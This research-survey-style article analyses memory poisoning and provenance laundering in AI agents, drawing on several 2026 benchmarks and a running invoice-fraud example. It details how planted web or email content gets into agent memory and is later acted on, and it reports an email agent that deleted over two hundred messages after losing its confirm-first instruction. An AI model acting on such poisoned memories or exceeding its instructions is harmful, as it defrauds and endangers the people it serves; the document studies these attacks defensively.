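# Provenance laundering in AI agent memory, and what counts as independent corroboration

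## What is agent memory, and why does it matter where a memory came from?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools to search the web, read email, edit files or make payments. On its own, a language model begins each session with only the text it is given. Many agents therefore have a long-term memory, which they write to in one session and retrieve from in later ones. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) divide its contents into factual memory (a user's preferences, a company's policies), experience memory (past tasks and how they turned out) and procedural memory (sets of steps for the agent to repeat). They rate procedural memory the most damaging to corrupt, because it directly governs what the agent does.

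Much of what an agent stores in memory comes from web pages, emails and documents that anyone could have written. Memory poisoning means putting false or harmful content into that memory so that it affects the agent's later behaviour. The provenance of a stored item is the record of where it came from and how it changed on the way. Provenance laundering, in the broad sense, is any process that makes untrusted content count as trusted even though no trusted party has vouched for it.

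### Write, retrieve, act

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) models how memory affects the world as a pipeline with three steps: write, retrieve and act. In the write step, the agent saves something to the store, usually after a language model has rewritten a conversation or observation as a short note, a process called consolidation. In the retrieve step, the system adds the note to the model's context beside the user's request, either because a search during a later task matches it or because the system loads the memory at the start of every session. In the act step, the agent answers or calls a tool.

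Louck's model gives each stored item five fields: its content, its origin, its scope, the time it was written, and the class of act it may license ("none", "inform" or "act"). Real systems tend to record less. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current agents for tracking where an entry came from.

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle invoices. The agent repeatedly fails to match one supplier's invoices to their orders, so it looks for help and reads a web page about that supplier. The page correctly says that the purchase-order number is in the reference field, not the header, but it also lists a fraudster's bank account as the supplier's. The agent saves both details in a single note: "Order number is in the reference field. Pay to account ending 4471." When the session ends, the page is no longer in the agent's context. A month later, an invoice arrives from the supplier.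 The agent retrieves the note, reads the invoice correctly, and pays the fraudster.

A memory that mixes useful facts with harmful instructions is harder to deal with than a plain lie. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a standard format for memory operations, reports a recovery test in which every non-destructive automatic clean-up procedure failed to remove harmful directives from otherwise legitimate memories, because removing the directive also destroyed the useful fact. The payment story is also realistic, and *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) opens with a similar case. An attacker places a payment procedure valid only through June 30 in an onboarding PDF. The agent stores the payment details but drops the expiry date, and on July 13 it may send an invoice payment to an obsolete account.

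Ordinary prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, works only when that text is in the context, whereas a poisoned memory can keep working after one successful write. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that passes off "forward outgoing invoices to this address" as the user's own preference. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, while an agent that stores the preference may leak every later one. Singh and Singhal (2026) found that unauthorised behaviour continued after standard remediation and stopped only when they purged the memory. An operator can patch the flaw, change the passwords and restart the agent, and it will still retrieve the poisoned memory.

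### Truth, source, confidence and authority

Four properties of a note are easy to confuse: whether it is true, where it came from, how confident it sounds, and what an agent is allowed to do based on it. The last is the note's authority. A note may have enough authority to inform an answer but not enough to permit a payment.

The tip and the account number in the invoice note came from the same source, but one is right and the other is wrong, so a claim's source doesn't determine whether it is true. "Untrusted" means only that nobody reliable has vouched for the claim.

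How confidently a memory is worded is separate from both. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) had five language models decide access requests for a user called Alice, whose true clearance was "viewer". Each model received a carried memory that Alice was an administrator, and Kwon varied only the wording. When the false memory was stated flatly, every model granted unauthorised access on 81% of requests, a figure that reflects the constructed stream of requests more than any difference between models. The rate was also 81% when the memory had a forged attribution to a "system of record". Adding "a user states" greatly reduced the rate for only one model, to 47%. But when Alice was described as "probably" an administrator, the rate dropped to between 0% and 40%, and with "recorded but never verified" it was 1% or less. The models responded far more to tone than to source. The scenarios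 are hand-built and none of the models is recent, so the ordering of these effects deserves more weight than the percentages. That ordering is still worrying for the invoice agent, because "Pay to account ending 4471" contains no hedge.

Neither truth nor a respectable source gives a memory authority, though authority is the property people most often try to infer from the others. A correct account number on a public forum is not an instruction to pay. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) demonstrates the point about sources with histories that contain no attacker. In one, an approver lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer. A later amendment narrows this to lunches. Then a routine entry in the company's purchasing system lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments", and the model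 that maintains the memory adds that category to the stored permission. The agent goes on to order $6,000 of reception refreshments. Every document is an honest company record, but the purchasing entry had no power to grant permission. Across the seven models tested as memory writers, structured memories updated step by step contained false authority for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. When false authority was present, the acting models followed it in 99.0% of trials.

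Someone who inspects the logs afterwards can also confuse what influenced an action with what supported it. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), separates the two and points out that a false memory can influence an action without supporting it at all. A log may prove that the agent paid because of the note, but it cannot prove that the note justified the payment.

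### How often poisoning works

Research on these attacks predates the current agents. In 2024, AgentPoison planted malicious examples in a store that the attacker could reach directly. In 2025, MINJA showed that an attacker could get records into memory through ordinary queries alone. The 2026 benchmarks are more demanding because they deliver the attack through material the agent reads during a task, then check what happens in a later session.

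MPBench, the benchmark of Dash and colleagues, has 3,240 attack cases and distinguishes four channels by which content gets written:

- an explicit instruction to remember something, which the agent obeys;
- a standing policy in the system prompt, such as "save relevant information", which the agent applies to whatever it reads;
- compaction, when the system condenses the history because the context is full or the session is ending;
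- the conversion of a completed task into a reusable skill.

The test used two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B. After each session, a judge model checked the memory store for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. A new session with a related request then tested whether the entry changed the agent's behaviour.

| Attack | Channel | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: later influence | Hermes: stored | Hermes: later influence |
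|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | Instruction | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Command that waits for the user's "yes" | Instruction | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repetition across inputs | Compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Plausible false fact | Standing policy | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| Invented record of a past success | Standing policy | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
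| Harmful step in a learned skill | Task to skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |

Averaged over the two agents, 50.46% of attacks got into memory, and 41.05% of the stored entries influenced a later session. The second rate counts only successful writes, so it is not the success rate of the whole attack. Multiplying the two rates for each attack, and weighting the attacks equally, puts overall success at roughly 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes, which are too far apart for an average to describe either agent. Hermes writes to memory more freely and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves a memory only when the model calls a search tool.

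MPBench covers only one model and two agents, so it provides little evidence about agents in general. But its storage rates are more worrying because, in the email, Slack and web cases, the harmful text arrived in a labelled block that the agent had instructions to treat as untrusted external data.

Chen and colleagues tested more combinations of agent, memory system and model, 24 in total. On average, the malicious content persisted in 84.2% of their 310 cases and led to a harmful external result in 50.3%. The largest drop came between recall and adoption, with agents recalling the content in 76.1% of cases and adopting it in 53.7%. Some of the attacks were delivered through direct instructions to the agent, and the benchmark doesn't specify how an attacker would get that access, so 50.3% is not an estimate of the risk to a typical user.

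MemoryDojo, from November 2026, tests the same attack on five open-source memory systems. Yang and colleagues built 155 sequences of tasks, some dozens of sessions long, and ran them on each system. The attack consisted of one poisoned passage appended to one tool result, normally in the first session. In the basic setting, with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, four of the systems stored the poison in some form in more than 97% of runs, and Mem0, which extracts short facts, did so in 60.75%. Retrieval varied more, from 33% of later sessions with Graphiti to 90% with A-MEM. In one Graphiti run, the store held the poison word for word, but the search returned only facts that left it out. Depending on the memory system, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 8% to 21% of later tasks, and at least once in 15% to 46% of runs. When a second model tuned the passage to each memory system, these ranges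 rose to 9% to 46% of tasks and 30% to 71% of runs.

A memory store that already holds plenty of harmless material gives some protection. With around 50 earlier conversations in memory, the poison never influenced a later task under Letta. Under Memora it influenced only 5.32% of later tasks, but 45.16% of runs had at least one affected task.

MemoryDojo also tracked copies of poisoned entries. An agent that acts on a poisoned note may record what it did in a new note that also contains the poison. With tuned attacks on A-MEM, about half of the sessions that retrieved any poison retrieved both the original entry and a later copy or rewrite. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries can make an instruction look like an established requirement. But each copy is an echo, a report that repeats an earlier one and adds no evidence. All the entries share one evidence root, the original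 document from which they descend, which here is a single tool result.

Companies already use a mild form of this for profit. Microsoft (2026) described "Summarize with AI" buttons that contain hidden instructions for the reader's assistant. Some of these instructions tell the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, which is a request for trust and hardly a factual claim. Microsoft counted more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

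Inspecting the text of a note doesn't catch every attack. Dash and colleagues tried four existing detectors for prompt injection. PromptArmor, the best of them off the shelf, caught 84.44% of the attacks that contained explicit commands or similar markers, but only 42.50% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. A fraudster's account number, for example, looks like any other account number. The main reason to keep a record of a note's origin is that it may be the only warning when the wording looks normal.

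### What "provenance laundering" has meant

Singh and Singhal used the term in April 2026 for external content that an agent later treats as having authority it should not have. In July, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, attributed it to consolidation, when a model rewrites an outside observation so that it looks like the user's own history. For example, a web page recommends resuming a certain workflow, and the model stores the recommendation under "user workflow memory".

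Definitions of provenance laundering differ on whether the agent has to rewrite what it stores. Suppose an agent saves a web page word for word and follows the page's instructions a month later. Singh and Singhal count this as laundering because they look at the moment of use. Xu and colleagues treat the reuse of raw records as a separate, older problem. A memory store that never rewrote anything would therefore prevent the failure Xu and colleagues describe, but not the one Singh and Singhal describe.

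Other authors have extended the term in different ways. In May, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used "memory laundering" in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* to describe summaries of toxic content that pass toxicity detectors but keep the hostile framing. In October, *Compaction Laundering* (2026) applied the idea to the summaries that coding agents make of their own long sessions, with no memory feature involved. Louck's version, from June, broadens the subject most. Besides the agent's own summaries, it covers a trusted tool that repeats an attacker's content, and several planted items that falsely appear to corroborate one another. This false corroboration requires no rewriting, and every item could keep an accurate label. The failure occurs when a person or a rule treats the number of reports as evidence.

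*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes provenance loss, where information about an item's source disappears, from laundering, where the item then appears to have a stronger role than its origin warrants. A note with no known source does little harm until the agent treats it as more than a rumour.

An agent could follow a rule that nothing from the open web can ever authorize a payment, whatever happens afterwards. Origin binding, which fixes an item's authority when it is written, starts from roughly this rule. The rule is safe, but suppliers do change banks and outsiders are often the first to know useful things, so a memory that could never gain authority would be useless for much of the work people want agents to do. Memories therefore seem to need some way to gain authority. The agent might find account 4471 on a second website, process three invoices without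 trouble while the note is in use, or learn that the supplier's finance office confirmed the account when someone called the number already on file. Most accountants would accept the phone call and be wary of the other two, but a system that just counts confirmations could count all three. To decide when a memory should gain authority, we need to know what makes the phone call different.

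## How does a memory lose its source between being read and being used?

An invoice agent can treat an account number from a phone call differently from one on a stranger's web page only if it still has a record of the source a month later. The agent no longer has that record for account 4471.

Louck sorts the laundering of memories into three channels:

- **Self-summarization:** the agent rewrites untrusted content in its own words and stores the result as its own note.
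- **Trusted-tool echo:** a tool that the agent trusts returns content that came from an untrusted source.
- **Manufactured corroboration:** an attacker plants several untrusted items that appear to agree with one another.

Only self-summarization and trusted-tool echo hide where a claim came from, and the invoice story can involve both.

### The invoice note, step by step

When the agent reads the supplier page, the text arrives as the output of a web tool, with the page's address attached, so a careful system has everything it needs to record the source. When the session ends, a language model condenses the text into the short note, and the store saves the note with the date and perhaps the agent's name as author.

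The note no longer includes the page's address. It has also turned a description into an instruction, because the page only listed an account, but the note is an order to pay it. A month later, a search returns the note alongside others that the agent wrote from its user's requests, and they look alike. An auditor who opened the memory store would find a short, businesslike entry written by the company's own agent.

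Trusted-tool echo can start from the same page. Suppose the agent, while it has the page open, also copies the account number into the empty bank-details field in the company's supplier database. When it looks the supplier up the next month, the database returns account 4471. The company trusts its database, and the connection may be authenticated, but authentication only establishes which system delivered the answer. Xu and colleagues make the same distinction between a tool's authenticated "envelope" and the data inside it. The fraudster's number now has a company record as its source, which is accurate but doesn't help the agent tell whether the number is genuine.

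The two channels also make each other worse. If the agent checks its note against the database, the numbers match because both came from the same web page.

### How often rewriting hides the source

Xu and colleagues measured self-summarization directly, using test cases built on AgentDojo, an existing benchmark with banking, Slack, travel and office tools. In each case a language model, the memory writer, turned an outside observation into a stored memory. Its prompt contained an instruction to write a helpful memory but none to track how far to trust the source. A memory counted as laundered if it presented the outside content as the user's own history, as support for a workflow, or as something like a confirmation. Across six small open models used as writers, the laundering rate on the 96 malicious cases ranged from 95.8% to 100%.

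The attacks succeeded much less often, with the harmful action going through in 5.2% to 49.0% of the same cases, depending on the writer. With Qwen2.5-3B as the writer, the laundering rate was 99.0% and attack success was 8.3%. When the raw observation was stored instead, the attack succeeded every time, and laundering was zero in the full results for one writer, Mistral-7B.

The two figures can differ this much because the laundering rate measures how a note presents its content, whereas attack success requires the agent to make one particular harmful tool call. A summary can still sound authoritative but omit a detail that the call needs. If the invoice note had read "This supplier has new bank details, use those", it would have presented a stranger's claim as company knowledge, but the fraudster would not have been paid because the account number was missing.

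Xu and colleagues argue that such a note is still dangerous. That seems right in principle, since a later session could supply the missing detail. But each of these cases has only one later task, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a later session would do so.

Inspecting a finished summary does not recover its source. Xu and colleagues tested a filter that searched completed summaries for signs of their origin, and it left attack success unchanged in every setting they tried. Wang and colleagues found something similar with hostile language. Cleaning the material before summarizing it greatly reduced its later influence, but cleaning only the summary could leave that influence in place.

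Laundering rates near 100% call for some caution, because the models writing the memories were small and the set-up made them write one for every case. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave seven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, long customer-service histories and let them decide what to remember. Each of 350 claims appeared in two versions of a history. The user stated the claim in one version, while in the other it came from a source with no power to authorize anything, such as a third-party report, and the user never adopted it. The models worked under seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from real products such as Mem0 and Letta.

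In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, at least some claims gained more authority than their source allowed. On average, 17.8% of the unauthorized claims did, far below the rates that Xu and colleagues report. But the models stored nothing for 74.0% of the unauthorized claims, and about two thirds of the claims they did store gained authority. When Zhan and colleagues marked the claim as something to keep, the share stored rose to 83.5% and the share that gained authority rose to 55.8%, again about two thirds of those stored. GPT-5.5's rate of 5.2% looks among the safest, but it stored only 11.2% of the claims.

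So the average is lower largely because some claims weren't stored. That is less likely to help in the invoice case, where the agent went looking for an answer and has every reason to save it. But when the prompt also told the models to preserve who had said something, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it, the share that gained authority fell to 9.9%, and the models stored almost as much as before.

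Zhan and colleagues also tested what models do with a memory whose source is missing. The models took the forbidden action in 50.3% of unauthorized cases and the permitted action in 49.4% of authorized ones. These rates are nearly equal, which means the models could not tell the two kinds of case apart. Mentioning the source in the text of the memory reduced forbidden actions only to 40.5%. A separate label stating the correct authority, stored alongside the text, reduced them to 5.8%.

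### From remark to fact

A rewrite can also change how certain a claim sounds, which matters when models give more weight to a claim's tone than to its source. To see what memory products do to a claim's wording, Kwon planted a casual remark in three memory stores, saying that Alice had become an administrator. In two of them, the products mem0 and LangMem, a language model extracts standalone facts from conversations. The third, a control, saved every turn word for word. In a later session, an agent received the stored memory and decided whether to grant Alice's access requests.

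Both products turned the remark into a flat statement of Alice's new status every time, a laundering rate of 100%, compared with 0% for the verbatim store.

This contrast is less informative than it looks. Kwon counted a memory as laundered if it asserted Alice's status without a word, such as "said" or "noted", marking it as somebody's report. The verbatim store puts a speaker label in front of each turn, which counts as such a marker, so the store was almost certain to score zero. The wordings used in the test also state the promotion outright, in a chatty tone, although Kwon calls the remark hedged. The products mainly removed the speaker and the chatty tone.

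Two smaller tests are better evidence that rewriting removes real doubt. Kwon gave claims about 12 people to Zep, a service that stores memories as a graph of facts. Zep recorded an unqualified fact for none of the 12 people when the claim contained "probably", but for 11 of them when the claim was a rumour. When the claim came with an attribution, Zep dropped the attribution for all 12. Kwon's follow-up, *FACTWASH* (2026), ran an automatic checker on what mem0 had stored from eight pieces of hedged hearsay and flagged five. About one in four of the checker's flags on real output is a false alarm, so the true number may be lower.

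An agent that listens in on office chat is at more risk of losing a claim's source or signs of doubt than one that only files correspondence. Kwon found that 55% of the faulty notes made from conversational hearsay had lost the marks of doubt or origin that came with the claim, compared with 7% of the faulty notes made from business email.

*Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) gives a plausible reason for this. Developers tune memory systems to use few tokens, respond quickly and retrieve the right answer. A "reportedly", a name or a date takes up space and rarely contains the answer, so dropping it serves all three goals. Kwon also checked whether the search step caused the loss. The numerical vectors that mem0 used for search still separated hedged from confident wordings perfectly, which leaves the rewriting as the step where the doubt is lost.

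### Warnings, distrust and a second source

Keeping a hedge in a memory does not always prevent unauthorized grants, because some hedges work less well than others. Kwon found that words that express possibility, such as "probably" and "might", cut unauthorized grants from 81% of requests to between 0% and 13%. Hearsay wordings cut them only to between 27% and 54%, and "reportedly" made no difference on four of the five models. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the models Kwon added later, mostly did discount hearsay, with unauthorized grants at 5%.

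The models' written explanations suggest two ways they came to grant access on an unverified clearance. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B ignored the word "reportedly". In 18 of its 19 grants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted that the clearance was unverified but granted access anyway.

When Alice was an administrator but the memory flatly described her as a viewer, the three models tested refused every legitimate request, so the pattern is not just a bias towards saying yes. It also appeared in budget approval, where a bare figure, an attributed figure and a forged official figure each produced a 38% rate of over-approval.

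Attaching a warning to a memory can help, but not reliably. Kwon added an "unverified" tag to the record mem0 had made, and unauthorized grants fell from 72% of requests to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. In another version of the access task, the tag had no effect on two of the five models.

The same tag worked better on the verbatim store, where unauthorized grants averaged 17%. Nearly all came from Qwen 2.5 72B, which made them despite the tag and the original wording. The other four models were at 6% or below. But without the tag, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld the grant when given the verbatim remark. The original wording and a warning seem to work better together than either does alone.

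Kwon then tried a stronger instruction, telling the agent that the memory was unreliable and that it must escalate any decision that depended on it. In the access task, this stopped every model from wrongly granting access. But when Kwon repeated the test with a correct memory, the agents escalated every request, including those they should have decided themselves, so the memory was effectively useless. The milder "unverified" tag also caused needless escalation when the memory was correct, in anywhere from 0% to 74% of requests.

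The agent made correct decisions again when Kwon gave it access to a company directory that listed Alice's true clearance. The three models tested then refused the requests that exceeded her clearance and approved the legitimate ones, without escalating any. They relied on the directory even when the false memory was flatly worded.

The test was small, and its directory was designed never to contain an outdated or planted entry, a limit that Kwon acknowledges. In the invoice story, the agent could also check the supplier database, but the agent itself had copied the account number into it. The check would return 4471, and the agent would pay the fraudster on the basis of two records instead of one. The experiment supports checking a source that got its information some other way, rather than just any second source.

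Kwon also tested instructing the agent to keep any doubt or attribution in the claim when writing it to memory. On hedged hearsay, this cut wrong grants from 45% to 10%, and it left statements that were confident to begin with usable. Kwon describes the instruction as hygiene and does not claim that it would stop an attacker. The fraudster in the invoice story never expressed any doubt about account 4471, so the agent had no hedge to preserve.

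### Laundering without an attacker

A memory can mislead an agent in these ways even if nobody planted it. Kwon built sessions in which somebody truthfully mentions early on that Alice is an administrator, before the conversation moves on. In half of the sessions, somebody later mentions that she has lost the role. Both mem0 and LangMem then corrected the memory, and the agent made no unauthorized grants in 16 requests. In the other half, Alice loses the role outside the conversation. Both products kept her administrator role in memory as an unqualified fact in all four of these sessions, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

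These cases are few, but the mechanism is ordinary. One of LangMem's stored notes dated the promotion to "last week", which becomes false within days. Similarly, if the supplier changed banks, an agent that had only the old note would have an account number that was once real but is now outdated.

Cerruti and colleagues call the general problem endogenous authorization laundering, "endogenous" because the false authority arises inside the system. The caterer whose lunch permission grew to cover receptions comes from their benchmark, EAL-Bench. Each test has a hidden ledger that records who may do what. False authority forms when the agent's memory permits an action that the ledger forbids, and it propagates when the agent carries out that action.

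How the writer updated the memory made a large difference. When the writer read the whole history at once and produced a structured list of permissions, the acting models carried out 0.8% of the unauthorized requests, averaged over procurement, cybersecurity and finance. When the writer worked step by step, seeing only its previous memory and the newest batch of messages, they carried out 27.7% on average and 45.9% in finance. A step-by-step writer can't detect its earlier mistakes because it never sees the original history again.

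Cerruti and colleagues traced the errors to two causes. In procurement and finance, writers mostly mistook a restatement by somebody without authority for a change in the permission itself. A separate test varied only how often somebody restated an old permission after a newer one had replaced it. False authority appeared for 0.5% of unauthorized requests with no restatements, 17.5% with two and 13.4% with four. In cybersecurity, the usual cause was that the model wrote an update that failed a validity check, so the system kept the old memory and a withdrawn permission stayed in force.

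To establish that the memory was responsible, Cerruti and colleagues replayed requests, replacing only the false memory with a correct one. The unauthorized action had occurred almost every time with the false memory, but it occurred in one of 390 trials with the correct one. Replacing the acting model instead made almost no difference. A better-behaved model would not have helped much, because the agent was already faithfully following incorrect permissions.

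An accurate source label would not have been enough either. Cerruti and colleagues tried deleting every stored permission that cited anyone without the power to grant it. False authority remained for 5.4% of unauthorized requests, because a record can cite the right manager but get the scope or expiry date wrong. Results were better when the writer rebuilt its memory from the full history of original messages after every third batch. Unauthorized actions fell to 4.3% on average, although new errors could enter with the next update.

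An agent's own log can also become a source. When Cerruti and colleagues fed the log of an agent's decisions back into its memory, the writers created 171 permission records that cited only the log. A control group given the same number of empty notices produced four. Unauthorized actions rose by less than three percentage points, so most of these records did little direct harm. The larger effect was on legitimate work, which was 14.3 points below the control.

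The histories in EAL-Bench are synthetic, but Cerruti and colleagues cite a real case from February 2026. An email agent had instructions to confirm with its owner before acting. It lost those instructions when the system compacted its context, then deleted more than two hundred messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

Ordinary software bugs can have the same effect. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes two that developers found in their memory system. When the system merged several notes into one, it rebuilt the record from a fixed list of fields and silently discarded any information about origin that was not on the list, including the count of earlier notes that supported the merged one. The second bug was in the first version of the code that assigned this support, which counted a note twice whenever the language model repeated its number during a merge,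 so a memory could be recorded as having two supporting notes when it had only one.

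## How can one lucky success make a poisoned memory trusted?

A note can gain undeserved support even without a counting bug, because some memory systems deliberately raise a note's score whenever a task succeeds with that note in the agent's context.

Many systems score a note's importance once, when they write it, and never revise the score. Simsek (2026) points out in *When to Forget* that a note can then be present during dozens of failures and remain as trusted as before. Agents often log their results anyway, so a system can use those results to detect stale notes with little extra work.

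A task can succeed for reasons unrelated to whether a note is true. Suppose that a week after the invoice agent saved its note about the supplier, an employee asks it to match an already paid invoice to its order. The agent retrieves the note, looks for the order number in the reference field as the note says, and finds it. The task doesn't involve a payment, so the agent never uses the other half of the note, "Pay to account ending 4471". But the system scores the note as a single item, so when it logs the success, it raises the score of the whole note, including the fraudster's account.

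For the account number, this is an incidental success, meaning that the task succeeded while the memory was in use but would have succeeded even if the number was wrong. It is hard to spot because the note's tip about the reference field was correct, and without that tip the agent would probably have failed again.

### What one success does to the score

Simsek's rule, called Memory Worth, keeps two counters for each note. After every task, the system adds credit to the success counter or the failure counter of each note it retrieved. In the simplest version, each of *k* retrieved notes gets a credit of 1/*k*. The score is then:

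Memory Worth = successes / (successes + failures)

A note that the agent has never retrieved scores 0.5. One success raises the invoice note from 0.5 to 1.0, the highest possible score. The size of the credit makes no difference, because an eighth of a success divided by an eighth of a success is 1.

A more cautious version starts every note with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Statisticians call this a Beta(1,1) prior, and the average it gives is:

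(1 + successes) / (2 + successes + failures)

If the matching task counts as one full success, the invoice note's score rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If the credit is split among eight notes, the score rises only to about 0.53. The same event can produce a score of 1.0, 0.67 or about 0.53, depending on how the success is counted.

For the account number, the right change is none at all. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief:

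odds after = odds before × (chance of success if the account is genuine / chance of success if it is false)

Matching an old invoice is equally likely to work whoever owns account 4471. If the chance of success is 95% whether or not the account is genuine, the likelihood ratio is 1, so someone who gave the account a 20% chance of being genuine before the task should still give it 20% afterwards.

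The same success is evidence for the tip. If the agent matches 95% of invoices when the tip is right and 30% when it is wrong, a match is about 3.2 times as likely when the tip is right, so one match raises a 50% belief in the tip to 76%. Bayes' rule updates belief in each of the two claims separately, but the memory system gives them a single score.

If fraudulent pages give correct tips about invoices as often as honest pages do, a correct tip is no evidence that a page is also right about bank accounts. The fraudster wants companies to keep and use the note, and including a correct tip is an easy way to achieve that, much as a double agent builds trust by giving true reports.

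A success that does depend on the account is stronger evidence. Suppose the supplier confirms that a payment arrived, which might happen 95% of the time if the account is genuine and 1% of the time if it isn't. The ratio is 95, which raises a 20% belief to 96%. Memory Worth would give this confirmation the same credit as the matching task, because its counters don't record what had to be true for the task to succeed.

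### Why more successes don't fix the problem

Simsek does not recommend acting on one success. Memory Worth labels a note "uncertain" until it has enough evidence, which Simsek sets at 10 retrievals. After that, a score above 0.60 makes the note "high-value", a score below 0.40 makes it "low-value", and anything between is "mixed-outcome". Simsek defines evidence as the sum of the split credits, so with eight notes per task, a literal reading would require 80 retrievals. Under either reading, the invoice note would still be "uncertain" after one matched invoice.

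The raw score can affect retrieval before the label does, though. In one of Simsek's experiments, the system ranks notes by 0.6 times their similarity to the query plus 0.4 times their Memory Worth, with no evidence threshold. A first success adds 0.20 to a note's ranking score, as much as a 0.33 increase in similarity would. The agent may then retrieve the note more often, which gives it more chances to reach the label's evidence threshold.

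The threshold does protect against chance. If an agent succeeds at half its tasks, a note that makes no difference still has a 17% chance of being present at seven or more successes in its first ten retrievals. That would make it "high-value" if every retrieval counted equally. More data reduces this risk. Simsek simulated 100 notes of known usefulness, with eight drawn at random for each task. The rank correlation between a note's score and its usefulness was 0.66 after 2,000 tasks (about 160 retrievals per note) and 0.89 after 10,000 (about 800 per note), so a threshold of ten looks low.

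More successes don't help when they share a cause. If the agent matches ten invoices using the tip, the tip explains all ten. Each match has an evidence ratio of 1 for the account number, so the combined ratio is also 1, but the note still passes the evidence threshold with a perfect score.

Simsek's main theorem shows that, if conditions stay stable and the agent keeps retrieving the note, Memory Worth converges to the probability that a task succeeds given that the note was retrieved. A longer history gives a better estimate, but for the invoice note that probability is mostly a fact about matching invoices. Simsek describes the score as a measure of association, not causation.

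Incidental successes are more common when the agent is capable. If an agent succeeds at 90% of tasks whatever is in its memory, ten tasks that use a note with no effect have a 99% chance of producing at least seven successes. The fixed 0.60 cut-off doesn't account for how often the agent would have succeeded without the note.

Task difficulty can also distort scores. Simsek simulated useful specialist notes that appeared only on hard tasks, where the base success rate was 28%, and general notes that also appeared on easy tasks, where it was 78%. The more useful notes tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.33 between score and usefulness. Counting only the hard tasks raised the correlation to 0.14, still far below 0.89. Simsek didn't simulate an attacker, but one could presumably exploit the same effect by writing notes that match easy, routine requests.

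### When a bad note travels with a good one

Splitting the invoice note in two, so that the tip and the account number have separate scores, helps only if the agent sometimes retrieves one without the other. Both notes would match almost any request about the supplier, so the agent would usually retrieve them together.

Simsek tested this problem with two simulated notes, an "anchor" with a usefulness of 0.90 and a "hitchhiker" with a usefulness of 0.05. When the agent always retrieved them together, both still scored about 0.49 after 10,000 tasks. When the anchor appeared alone in 10% of the tasks, the scores were 0.496 and 0.490. Simsek reports that a meaningful difference emerged only when the anchor appeared alone in about 30% of the tasks, and warns that this figure is specific to the simulation.

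Even that difference seems to be small. When the anchor always appeared alone, it scored 0.546. Mixing 0.49 and 0.546 in the right proportions gives 0.496 for the 10% case, exactly as Simsek found, but only about 0.507 for the 30% case. Both notes would still be "mixed-outcome". The hitchhiker's score also has no reason to fall, because whenever the agent retrieves it, the anchor is there too. (Simsek reports a score of 0.000 for the hitchhiker when the anchor always appeared alone, but a note that the agent never retrieves should stay at 0.5 by Simsek's own definition.)

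The same thing happened with real text. Simsek stored 20 sentences and used a standard embedding model, which turns text into numerical vectors, to find the ones closest to each query. One sentence explained how to reverse a list in Python. Another described general list methods and didn't help with reversing, but the search kept returning both for the same questions. After 3,000 tasks, both scored 0.77.

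The experiment also shows that Memory Worth lowers the score of a false note that makes tasks fail, although slowly. One sentence contained facts about Czechoslovakia that were correct for the first 100 tasks and wrong afterwards. Its score peaked at about 0.97, fell below 0.40 near task 300, and ended at 0.17, so it took about 200 tasks to offset its earlier successes. The account number would not make a matching task fail, so its score would never start to drop. The experiment's tasks were simpler than an agent's real work, since a task counted as a success if the retrieved sentences contained the right keywords.

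Simsek tested a system that retrieves high-scoring notes more often, which could make the problem worse by favoring early winners, and found no collapse. After 10,000 tasks, scores correlated with usefulness at about 0.90, slightly better than the 0.89 with random retrieval, because notes that the agent retrieved more often also had more chances to fail. This held even when the system never forced the agent to try low-scoring notes.

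The result is encouraging for ordinary mistakes but less so for poisoning. Simsek used a setting called temperature to control how strongly scores affected retrieval. If temperature has its usual meaning, a note with a perfect score was only about 1.4 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of zero, so the feedback loop was weak. The simulation had no attacker, and each note's usefulness stayed fixed. The correction also depends on bad notes causing failures, and the invoice note doesn't cause one until someone notices that money is missing.

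### How other systems respond to a success

Four other systems use outcomes in different ways:

- Weighted Memory Tree, by Dao, Kathalkar and Eaton (2026), in *Weighted Memory Tree*, organizes an agent's record of a long task and decides which parts to keep in context.
- MAPLE-Guard, by Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE-Guard*, protects groups of agents that share a memory.
- SuperLocalMemory, by Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, stores memories on the user's own machine and scores the agents that write them.
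- DREAM, by Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, gradually weakens memories that look abnormal.

| System | What gets the credit | Effect of one success | Main limit on that credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory Worth | Every retrieved note | Score goes from 0.5 to 1.0 | Label stays "uncertain" until 10 retrievals |
| Weighted Memory Tree | The record of the action that succeeded | Score becomes 0.75 | Score decays when the system considers the record but doesn't select it |
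| MAPLE-Guard | Every note in use | Trust rises by 0.03, and utility moves a fifth of the way to 1 | Separate checks on origin and content |
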